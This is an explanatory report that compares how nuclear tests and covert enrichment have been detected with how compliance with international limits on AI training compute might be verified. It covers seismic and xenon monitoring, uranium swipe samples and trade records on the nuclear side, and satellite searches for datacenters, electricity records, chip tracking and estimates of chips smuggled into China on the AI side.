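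On May 11 and 13, 1998, India tested nuclear weapons under a new government, and American intelligence gave no warning. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the US Congress, gives several reasons. Analysts checked the site regularly but not constantly, and the agencies collected far more images than their staff could examine. Many analysts thought a test would be too irrational for India to attempt, although the ruling party had campaigned on adding nuclear weapons to the arsenal. India also tried harder to hide its preparations, and the protest of 1995 may have helped it do so by showing what American satellites could detect.

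According to Burr, the satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analyzed them in time. Pokhran was one of the most closely watched places in India, so the failure was not due to looking in the wrong place.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

India announced two small explosions on May 13, but seismic stations outside the country did not detect them. The network that now looks for such tests was only partly built then. It belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities are certified. These facilities record ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material.

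An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mainly produces P-waves, the fast waves that squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two types to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also check the depth, since an event tens of kilometers down can't be a test.

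*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) applies the comparison to North Korea's tests and six small tremors that followed them. At a single station in South Korea, the probability that any one of the six belonged with the explosions was below 0.004 percent. According to the paper, this clear separation applies only to those aftershocks, not to natural earthquakes in the area.

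North Korea's third test, on February 12, 2013, had a magnitude of about 4.9. Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a relation fitted to past tests:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock. It is about 4.45 for the old, hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and about 4.05 for Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the signal. For the 2013 test, using 4.45 gives a yield of 4 kilotons and using 4.05 gives 14. Most published estimates were between about 6 and 16 kilotons. Outsiders could be sure there had been an explosion, but they knew its size only within a factor of two or three.

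### Xenon

Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, while seismic waves can't, because a large enough pile of ordinary explosives would produce similar waves. Splitting uranium or plutonium creates several radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock.

According to the CTBTO, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations registered North Korea's 2013 test. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports no significant detections of radioactive gas in the first three weeks at stations in and around Japan. Then, on April 8 and 9, the station at Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometers from the test site, recorded xenon-133 and xenon-131m together at unusual levels. The CTBTO (2013) reported lower levels at Ussuriysk in Russia.

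Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5 days and xenon-131m about 12, so the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m halves roughly every nine days, after a correction for new xenon from decaying iodine. Analysts can work backward from the ratio to the date of the fission. The CTBTO calculated that the fission happened more than 50 days before the detection, and the test had taken place 55 days before it. Weather data showed that air from the test site could have reached the stations.

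Reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so the CTBTO cautioned that it was still ruling out other sources. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, concluded from the measurements that the site had released xenon more than once, each time 1 to 10 percent of the amount a 10-kiloton explosion produces. They couldn't tell whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium. The delay was long partly because the mountain held the gas in, and a well-sealed test may release no detectable xenon.

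### Lop Nur and Punggye-ri

The network's limits became a diplomatic problem in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on June 22, 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. Its estimated positions for them are about 60 kilometers apart. The network can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, and both events were far below that, so the CTBTO couldn't determine their cause. The treaty provides for inspections to settle such disputes, but it isn't in force because nine of the states that must ratify it haven't.

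A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude of 2.75, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake education group in California. The relation above, extrapolated well below its intended range, would give a yield of 5 to 20 tonnes for an explosion packed tightly in rock. A test of several hundred tonnes would have produced this magnitude only if a cavity had muffled it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, leaves open whether a test was too small for the network to detect, the network's analysts missed one, or none took place.

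In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and found no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the tunnel area without leaving any visible sign. The public evidence is too weak to support or refute the accusation, though the United States may have unpublished evidence.

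Satellite images indicate that China has expanded its Lop Nur nuclear test site. NPR's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (2021) reported new roads and a possible new tunnel. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, also found possible construction in the vertical shaft area. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the analyst Tong Zhao described larger equipment areas and more housing. China could use such tunnels for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, as the United States does in Nevada.

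*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that American researchers carried out to get better at recognizing muffled nuclear tests.

North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 2017. It blew up the tunnel entrances at its Punggye-ri site in front of journalists in 2018, and in 2022 satellite images showed workers reopening one of them. Tremors at the site have become much more common since the last test, according to Metcalfe's *North Korea's nuclear tests have turned this mountain into an earthquake hot spot*. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) counts about 100 reliable events, almost all below magnitude 3 and so weak that only two of the CTBTO's stations can detect them. These tremors make it harder to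 be sure that a small signal from the site isn't a new test.

### Uranium on a cloth

Xenon-133 is gone within a few months, but half of any quantity of uranium-235 remains after 700 million years. When uranium gas leaks from a pipe or a centrifuge, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, often around a thousandth of a millimeter across, that settle on floors, walls and ducts. Cleaning removes most of them, but a laboratory needs only a few because each contains billions of uranium atoms.

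IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with squares of cotton cloth and send them to specialized laboratories, where technicians find individual uranium particles and measure the share of uranium-235 in each. A particle with 3 or 60 percent, far above the natural share, must have come from enriched material, so inspectors learn about the process as well as the building.

Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran where Iran had developed centrifuges under the cover of a watch factory. Inspectors asked to take samples there early in 2003. Iran refused until August, and by then it had renovated the building. The cloths that inspectors wiped on surfaces still picked up particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, which did not fit Iran's account of its program. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

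The highly enriched particles took longer to explain. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and in 2005 the IAEA found that most of them matched Pakistani equipment. So the particles correctly showed that highly enriched uranium had touched something in the room, but not that Iran had made it.

The site at Turquzabad, a district near Tehran, was only a warehouse. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, identified it in a speech in September 2018, and satellite images showed that Iran had been removing containers from it. IAEA inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, some with altered isotope ratios. The agency concluded that the containers had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from elsewhere, and rejected Iran's explanations as not credible. In Syria, inspectors also found uranium particles at Al Kibar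 after the government had cleared away the reactor.

Sampling is seriously limited by the need for access to the site. It also can't locate sites, and in both Iranian cases other people had already identified the location.

### What computing leaves behind

A centrifuge changes the isotopic makeup of uranium, and the change can be measured in particles of that uranium. Chips give off heat, and neighbors can hear their fans, but neither the heat nor the noise contains a record of the program the chips ran.

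The difference is greatest after the work ends. If inspectors entered a datacenter two years after its owner had removed the chips, much as they entered the emptied warehouse at Turquzabad, they could estimate from the cooling equipment and wiring how much computing the building had held. Electricity records might show how much power it had used. But the inspectors could not learn from floor swabs whether anyone had trained a model there, or how large the model was. The owner could have copied the model's weights to another building and deleted the originals.

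AI also has no equivalent of a test explosion. A developer can test a finished model on the machines that trained it, and no outside instrument would register anything unusual. A public release reveals some of what a model can do, but the developer chooses whether and when to release it. Even then, outsiders can't tell from the model's answers how many operations its training took or which country the chips were in. To check whether past training stayed within a limit, inspectors would have to rely on records made during the run, such as logs, and on evidence that the operator had not altered them.

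## How small a datacenter can be and still be found

Inspectors can check a datacenter's logs only if they know it exists. At a known site, an analyst can estimate power by counting cooling units. Finding an unknown site means picking it out from all the other buildings in a country, and how hard that is depends heavily on the site's size.

### Checking a lead and searching a country

Someone who knows roughly where a datacenter is can confirm its location quickly. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* (2025), a set of notes on small trials of open-source analysis, describes a test of this on Stargate Abilene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published photographs of the site and named the town. The tester looked at free Google Earth images, then paid $200 for a recent commercial image, which arrived in an hour and a half.

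According to the notes, satellite images seem most useful for confirming clues found elsewhere. Google Earth's pictures were often more than a year old, and commercial images cost $8 per square kilometer with a minimum of 25 square kilometers. At that price, imaging all of China once would cost about $77 million. A government could pay that but a private group could not, so the harder problem for a government is telling datacenters apart from everything else in the pictures. The free Sentinel-2 images show newly cleared land but not cooling units, and a datacenter inside an existing building may need no clearing.

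Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its *AI Data Centers* database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The database listed 75 sites in early August 2026 and 99 by early December. On December 3, Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch also has to estimate the world total, which it does from chip sales.

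The rise from 15 to 46 percent is weak evidence of how small a site outsiders can find, because Epoch works mostly from the largest sites down, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. With some exceptions, it also leaves out datacenters that opened before 2024. The sites in its database average nearly 160 megawatts of IT power. Epoch warns that many datacenters under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing. When its staff know the city or county but can't find the site in published images, they search for documents, which often give a more precise address.

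### Clymer's classifier

The usual estimate that satellites reliably reveal datacenters above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that recognizes datacenters in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reports that the program found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

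Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small datacenters would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no datacenter between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the sample contained or how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flagged. If there were 20 large sites, a program that normally misses one in ten would still find them all about 12 percent of the time. A program that labeled every large flat-roofed building a datacenter would also have a perfect score, but it would be useless for searching a country.

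The test suggests that software can recognize large datacenters that nobody has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten interpret it similarly, noting that one study can't establish the smallest detectable size and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Datacenters below 10 megawatts are also likely to be harder to identify because of their cooling equipment. This equipment usually distinguishes a datacenter from other buildings, but smaller datacenters need a more ordinary kind. Koopmanschap and Barten examine this for four datacenter sizes.

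A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 megawatts. It needs a large cooling plant, a substation and heavy power lines, and often its owner has announced it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding such a site would be difficult, though they don't rule it out.

A datacenter with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, which is small for so much cooling. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

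A cooling tower on a small building is therefore unusual, but the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, almost all of them below that size, and even three percent of them is well over 100,000. An analyst would have to look for a cooling plant that is much too big for its building, which takes better images and more judgment than spotting a tower. Even large sites may lack this sign, as Amazon's standard datacenter does.

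At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 megawatt, standard designs from the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same machines. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, and those buildings contain 19 percent of commercial floor space.

A datacenter with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container. Its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have similar packaged air conditioners. It draws about 100 kilowatts, half as much as the thousand-centrifuge plant described at the start. Larger datacenters are easier to spot, but one this size is about as inconspicuous as a small enrichment plant.

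Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. They might settle some doubtful cases at 1,000 H100-equivalents, but their pictures show the same equipment as satellite images, and a government can keep them out of its airspace.

### Electricity records

Electricity meters could reveal a datacenter that looks like a warehouse. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night, whereas a datacenter's load tends to be high and nearly constant. Someone with access to a utility's records could list every customer with this pattern and investigate each one.

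Many other customers fit the description. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts, with 70 percent confidence. They thought this was probably an undercount because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. Few of those datacenters would have been full of AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, more than 80 percent of the electricity that datacenters used in 2024 went to work other than AI.

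Cryptocurrency mines are even closer in size to AI datacenters. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest could draw as much as 500 megawatts. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also run day and night.

At 10 megawatts, the list of suspected sites might still be short enough for a government to visit each one. At 1 megawatt, there are between about 1,300 and 30,000 datacenters alone, and the list would also include cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. A load of 100 kilowatts is normal for a mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of those.

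Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent, so that using both narrows the search more than either does alone. This assumption holds when an owner disguises a building but not its electricity use, but it holds less well for other facilities that resemble datacenters. A cryptocurrency mine's machines create both a flat electrical load and a need for a lot of cooling, so the mine resembles a datacenter in both images and electricity records.

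Access is the other weakness of electricity records. A foreign analyst can buy a satellite image, but can get electricity records only from the utility or its government, and the government may be the one hiding the site. An owner can also stay out of the utility's records altogether by generating power on site, though this leaves other signs, as xAI's turbines in Memphis did.

### Limits that no photograph can check

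The size of datacenter that matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits on computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Another proposal would ban runs above 10²⁵, and two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban runs above 10²⁷.

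The last two also limit the speed of a cluster, a group of connected chips. *Keep the Future Human* would require a license for clusters above 10¹⁸ operations a second and ban those above 10²⁰. *A Narrow Path* sets both limits ten times lower. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so *Keep the Future Human* would require a license above about 1,000 H100s and ban clusters above 100,000. The limits in *A Narrow Path* are equivalent to about 100 and 10,000 H100s. Counting eight-bit operations instead would halve these numbers of chips. Satellites could help enforce both bans, but they would miss many of the clusters that need a license.

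A site's size also determines how long it takes to break a limit on training. *An International Agreement* assumes that chips achieve half of their peak speed:

Training time = operations / (number of H100s × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

This gives the time in seconds. The table combines it with the cooling equipment at each size, assuming all the chips are in one place.

| H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Cooling visible outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
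|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 0.02 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly well matched to what satellites can see, because a single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to run for three years to break it. Satellites are less suited to enforcing a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break it in less than two weeks and would look like a hospital's chiller plant.

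*An International Agreement* therefore requires owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the proposal requires training runs to be monitored, and two years to reach the level at which it bans them. The drafters considered a lower limit on cluster size but thought it would be increasingly impractical to enforce.

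The proposal does not assume that satellites can find a cluster of 16 chips. It rates satellite and aerial images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, and gives them no role at 100 or below. Electricity records have no rating below 10,000. For smaller clusters, the proposal relies mainly on compulsory declarations, sales records and informants. Governments would register the largest clusters on the first day, those above 1,000 chips within ten days, those above 100 within a hundred days, and the rest within two years.

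### Better algorithms and training across several sites

Any fixed size limit becomes less protective over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in a datacenter with cooling towers in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in a datacenter with ordinary chillers in 2024.

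Chips also do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Together, the two trends cut the power needed to train a model of a given ability nearly fivefold each year. A project that first needed 10 megawatts would need about 2 after one year and 0.4 after two, if its owner could get the newest chips. Both rates are estimates of past trends, and either could change. The trends would probably slow if an agreement tracked new chips and restricted research on algorithms, as *An International Agreement* proposes.

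A search for very large sites might be enough if the concern is only the most capable models at any given time, because better algorithms help everyone and the companies or states with the most computing can stay ahead. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, smaller sites matter a great deal, because the number of buildings that could produce such a model grows every year.

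An owner can also divide the chips among several places. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, groups of chips work out changes from different batches of data and combine their results. Doing this quickly requires fast connections, so companies usually put the chips for a large run in one or a few datacenters. Google trained its Gemini models across several datacenters. Researchers have reduced the traffic between groups by letting each group take many steps before combining results.

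*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of splitting a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 datacenters with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is in the gap where Clymer's classifier was not tested on any datacenters, and near the bottom of the range where cooling towers make economic sense. The paper suggests that a state that wanted to cheat could afford to split the run even if doing so made training 30 percent more expensive.

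Splitting a project also makes it harder to keep secret in some ways. If searchers had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each site, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. One discovery might not lead them to the others, but it would show that the state was cheating. The sites would also have to exchange data over outside lines, whereas most of the traffic in a single datacenter never leaves the building. So each site is harder to spot in a photograph, but it isn't clear that the project as a whole is harder to detect.

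The paper recommends that an agreement track AI chips as well as datacenters, and rely more on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by comparing three tasks: finding hidden chips, controlling new ones and monitoring known ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as the limit falls. But if new chips were tracked from the factory, searchers would only need to find those that were already missing when the agreement began.

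### Owners who hide

The estimates so far assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the datacenter. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement*, however, says intelligence services could probably locate datacenters down to about 10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 if it had the chips. All three are judgments, and the last two share an author, Aaron Scher, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

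A hidden datacenter still needs power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, including infrared ones, and inspecting suspicious places. According to the paper, searches would probably struggle to find datacenters that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. Vibration sensors might help confirm an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so investigators would first need a lead on its location.

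A large datacenter would be hard to hide in orbit. Marcy (2026) calculated in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* that a 5-gigawatt datacenter would need about 15 square kilometers of solar panels, a square nearly 4 kilometers on a side. At an altitude of about 500 kilometers, it would look almost as wide as the Moon and shine brighter than Venus after sunset and before sunrise. Current plans involve many smaller satellites. SpaceX has applied to launch a million, Starcloud 88,000 and Blue Origin 51,600. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 300 square meters of panels, three times as much as a current Starlink satellite has, and would be near the limit of what the naked eye can see. Telescopes could easily detect it but would not reveal what its chips were computing.

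The number of missing chips limits what an owner could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Satellite images would therefore have to be combined with better records of who bought the chips.

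## Trade records: nuclear procurement networks and AI chip shipments

A state that builds a secret enrichment plant usually has to buy some of the equipment abroad. Each sale can leave a purchase order, a license application and a shipping manifest, sometimes years before there is a building to photograph. An analyst can use these records to learn what a state wants, but the destinations they list are less reliable because buyers with something to hide lie on the paperwork. AI chip smugglers do the same, and their shipments are harder to pick out because far more people buy AI chips than centrifuge parts.

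### Control lists, refused licenses and odd inquiries

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which keeps two lists of goods that its members should sell only under license. One covers equipment made specifically for nuclear work. The other covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The group added this second list in 1992, after inspectors found out how much Iraq had bought on the open market.

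The dual-use list sets technical thresholds because a centrifuge needs unusually good versions of ordinary parts. An aluminum tube is listed if it is more than 75 millimeters across and its alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. Frequency changers, which supply the high-frequency alternating current that drives a rotor, are listed if they can run at 600 hertz or more (mains electricity runs at 50 or 60) and also meet limits on power and precision.

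Members tell each other when they refuse a license, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting the government that refused it. If the buyer tries another country, officials there may already know about the first attempt. Analysts can also learn from refusals which parts a program still lacks.

Suppliers often learn of a purchase before any government does. In 1978 the British MP Frank Allaun asked in the House of Commons about frequency changers that a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric was selling to Pakistan, supposedly for a textile mill. Britain tightened its controls, but some of the units had already reached Pakistan. Since the mid-2000s the IAEA has asked companies to voluntarily report suspicious inquiries.

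A purchase inquiry can be hard to interpret. In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security published evidence that an Iranian company had tried to order 100,000 ring magnets from China, enough for 50,000 of Iran's basic centrifuges. The physicist Yousaf Butt replied that such magnets are common parts used, for example, in loudspeakers. The inquiry also did not prove that the company received the magnets.

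### What customs data can find

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a shared list of more than 5,000 six-digit codes. Code 8401.20 covers machinery that separates isotopes, but a smuggler has no reason to use it. Frequency changers fall under the same code as phone chargers, so the few hundred that a small enrichment plant might need would be too few to notice in the national totals.

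Records of individual shipments are more useful. In 2020 C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched more than 125 million trade and tender records for companies that had supplied the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programs. The United States and Japan had already listed 113 suspected foreign suppliers of Pakistan's program. C4ADS found 46 more, many of them in shipping hubs such as Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

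The search made the official list about 40 percent longer, which is a good result for public data. But the added names are only suspects, and some may have sold harmless goods legally, so the false alarm rate is unknown. C4ADS also started from known nuclear organizations, and the same method would have much more trouble with a program whose buyers nobody had identified.

### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts, and used both to build the plant at Kahuta. Pakistan bought the equipment in Europe piece by piece. From the 1980s Khan and several of the suppliers also sold to other states, including Iran, North Korea and Libya.

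Libya wanted 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. At the 5 SWU a year per machine given earlier, they would have enriched enough uranium for about nine bombs a year. The network split the work among several countries, so no single country's records showed the whole order. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, ordered aluminum parts from a Malaysian workshop called SCOPE, which shipped them to a trading company in Dubai. SCOPE later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comprehensive export control law. Firms in Turkey supplied electrical parts.

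In early October 2003 a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying some of these goods from Dubai to Libya. After it passed through the Suez Canal, American and British officials had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Searchers there found centrifuge parts in five containers whose contents the manifest listed as used machine parts.

The officials knew which ship to stop because the CIA had a source inside the network. They still missed a container of parts on board, and that container reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had given up its program by then and reported the delivery itself.

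Trade records became more useful after the seizure, which gave investigators the starting point they needed to work back through invoices and shipping papers from one supplier to the next.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. The tubes were 81 millimeters across and 900 millimeters long, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing them because they were wider than 75 millimeters. Officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan that summer.

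CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. They argued that the alloy was too expensive for rockets and the specifications too strict. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed, partly because of the walls. The highest speed a thin spinning tube can survive depends on the metal's strength σ and density ρ:

v = √(σ / ρ)

For this alloy, the limit on wall speed is about 450 meters a second. A thicker wall makes the rotor heavier without letting it spin faster, so designers of rotors this size would want walls of about a millimeter. The tubes also had the same alloy and dimensions as those Iraq had used since the 1980s in an 81-millimeter artillery rocket.

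Most American agencies nevertheless sided with the CIA in a joint estimate in October 2002, but the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. A month earlier Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that winter, examined the rocket program, and reported in March 2003 that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. American investigators reached the same conclusion after the invasion. Iraqi engineers had made the specifications stricter, hoping to make the rockets more accurate.

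The trade records in this case were accurate. Iraq was secretly buying a banned item that could have been related to centrifuges, but the CIA gave too little weight to an ordinary use that fitted the measurements better.

### Where AI chips come from

Many workshops can make a centrifuge part, so a state can often replace a supplier that refuses to sell. Advanced AI chips depend on far fewer suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI tracks how much of TSMC's wafers and packaging, and of this memory, each leading chip designer uses per quarter.

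Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered datacenter, and could stop production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible for now. This makes chip production easier to monitor than the production of nuclear equipment, where SCOPE was an ordinary machine shop.

Still, a front company can deceive even TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020, and found a TSMC chip inside. According to press reports, the chip came from an order by Sophgo, another Chinese company, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million such chips before it stopped.

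US rules now require chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is restricted unless they can show otherwise. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since November 19 narrows the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not an approved company. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

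The main difficulty in using trade records to find a secret AI datacenter is the number of chips shipped. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. A secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 0.5% of those shipments. New computing capacity from all AI chips is doubling every nine months.

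### Matching chips to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips, mostly from companies' accounts. Chip companies report revenue when they deliver chips, and Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate how many they sold. It then divides the chips among buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and publishes the median.

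*How to Catch a GPU* reports that this method matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million went to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. The five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China.

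These counts are rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its count of Oracle's Nvidia chips, which it had included twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The double counting had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That is about the total number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think have no traceable owner, though they count chips, not H100-equivalents.

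An agreement that banned undeclared sites above 10,000 chips would need far more accurate chip counts, because 10,000 is only 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million. Company revenue can't show whether a gap that small comes from a secret datacenter, unsold stock or chips still at the server factory. A registry of serial numbers could, but only for chips that governments had tracked from the start.

Epoch AI's ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips, because they count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much computing five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

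### How many chips reach China illegally

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions created a smuggling trade, and researchers have tried to estimate its size much as others estimate tax evasion.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines both the diversion of chips from legitimate sales channels and their resale. For diversion, it lists every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing capacity.

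Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as arriving there, though it also says that the company diverted most of what it ordered. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had found equipment for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but the reporting doesn't prove it.

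Epoch AI then adjusts the alleged amounts down for error and up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that public cases probably make up about a quarter of the total, but could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. No direct evidence supports the one-quarter figure, which is based partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. After both adjustments, the median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China.

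Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The median estimate is 700,000 chips. Averaging the two models gives 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

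Other researchers have published lower figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS work to 2025. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

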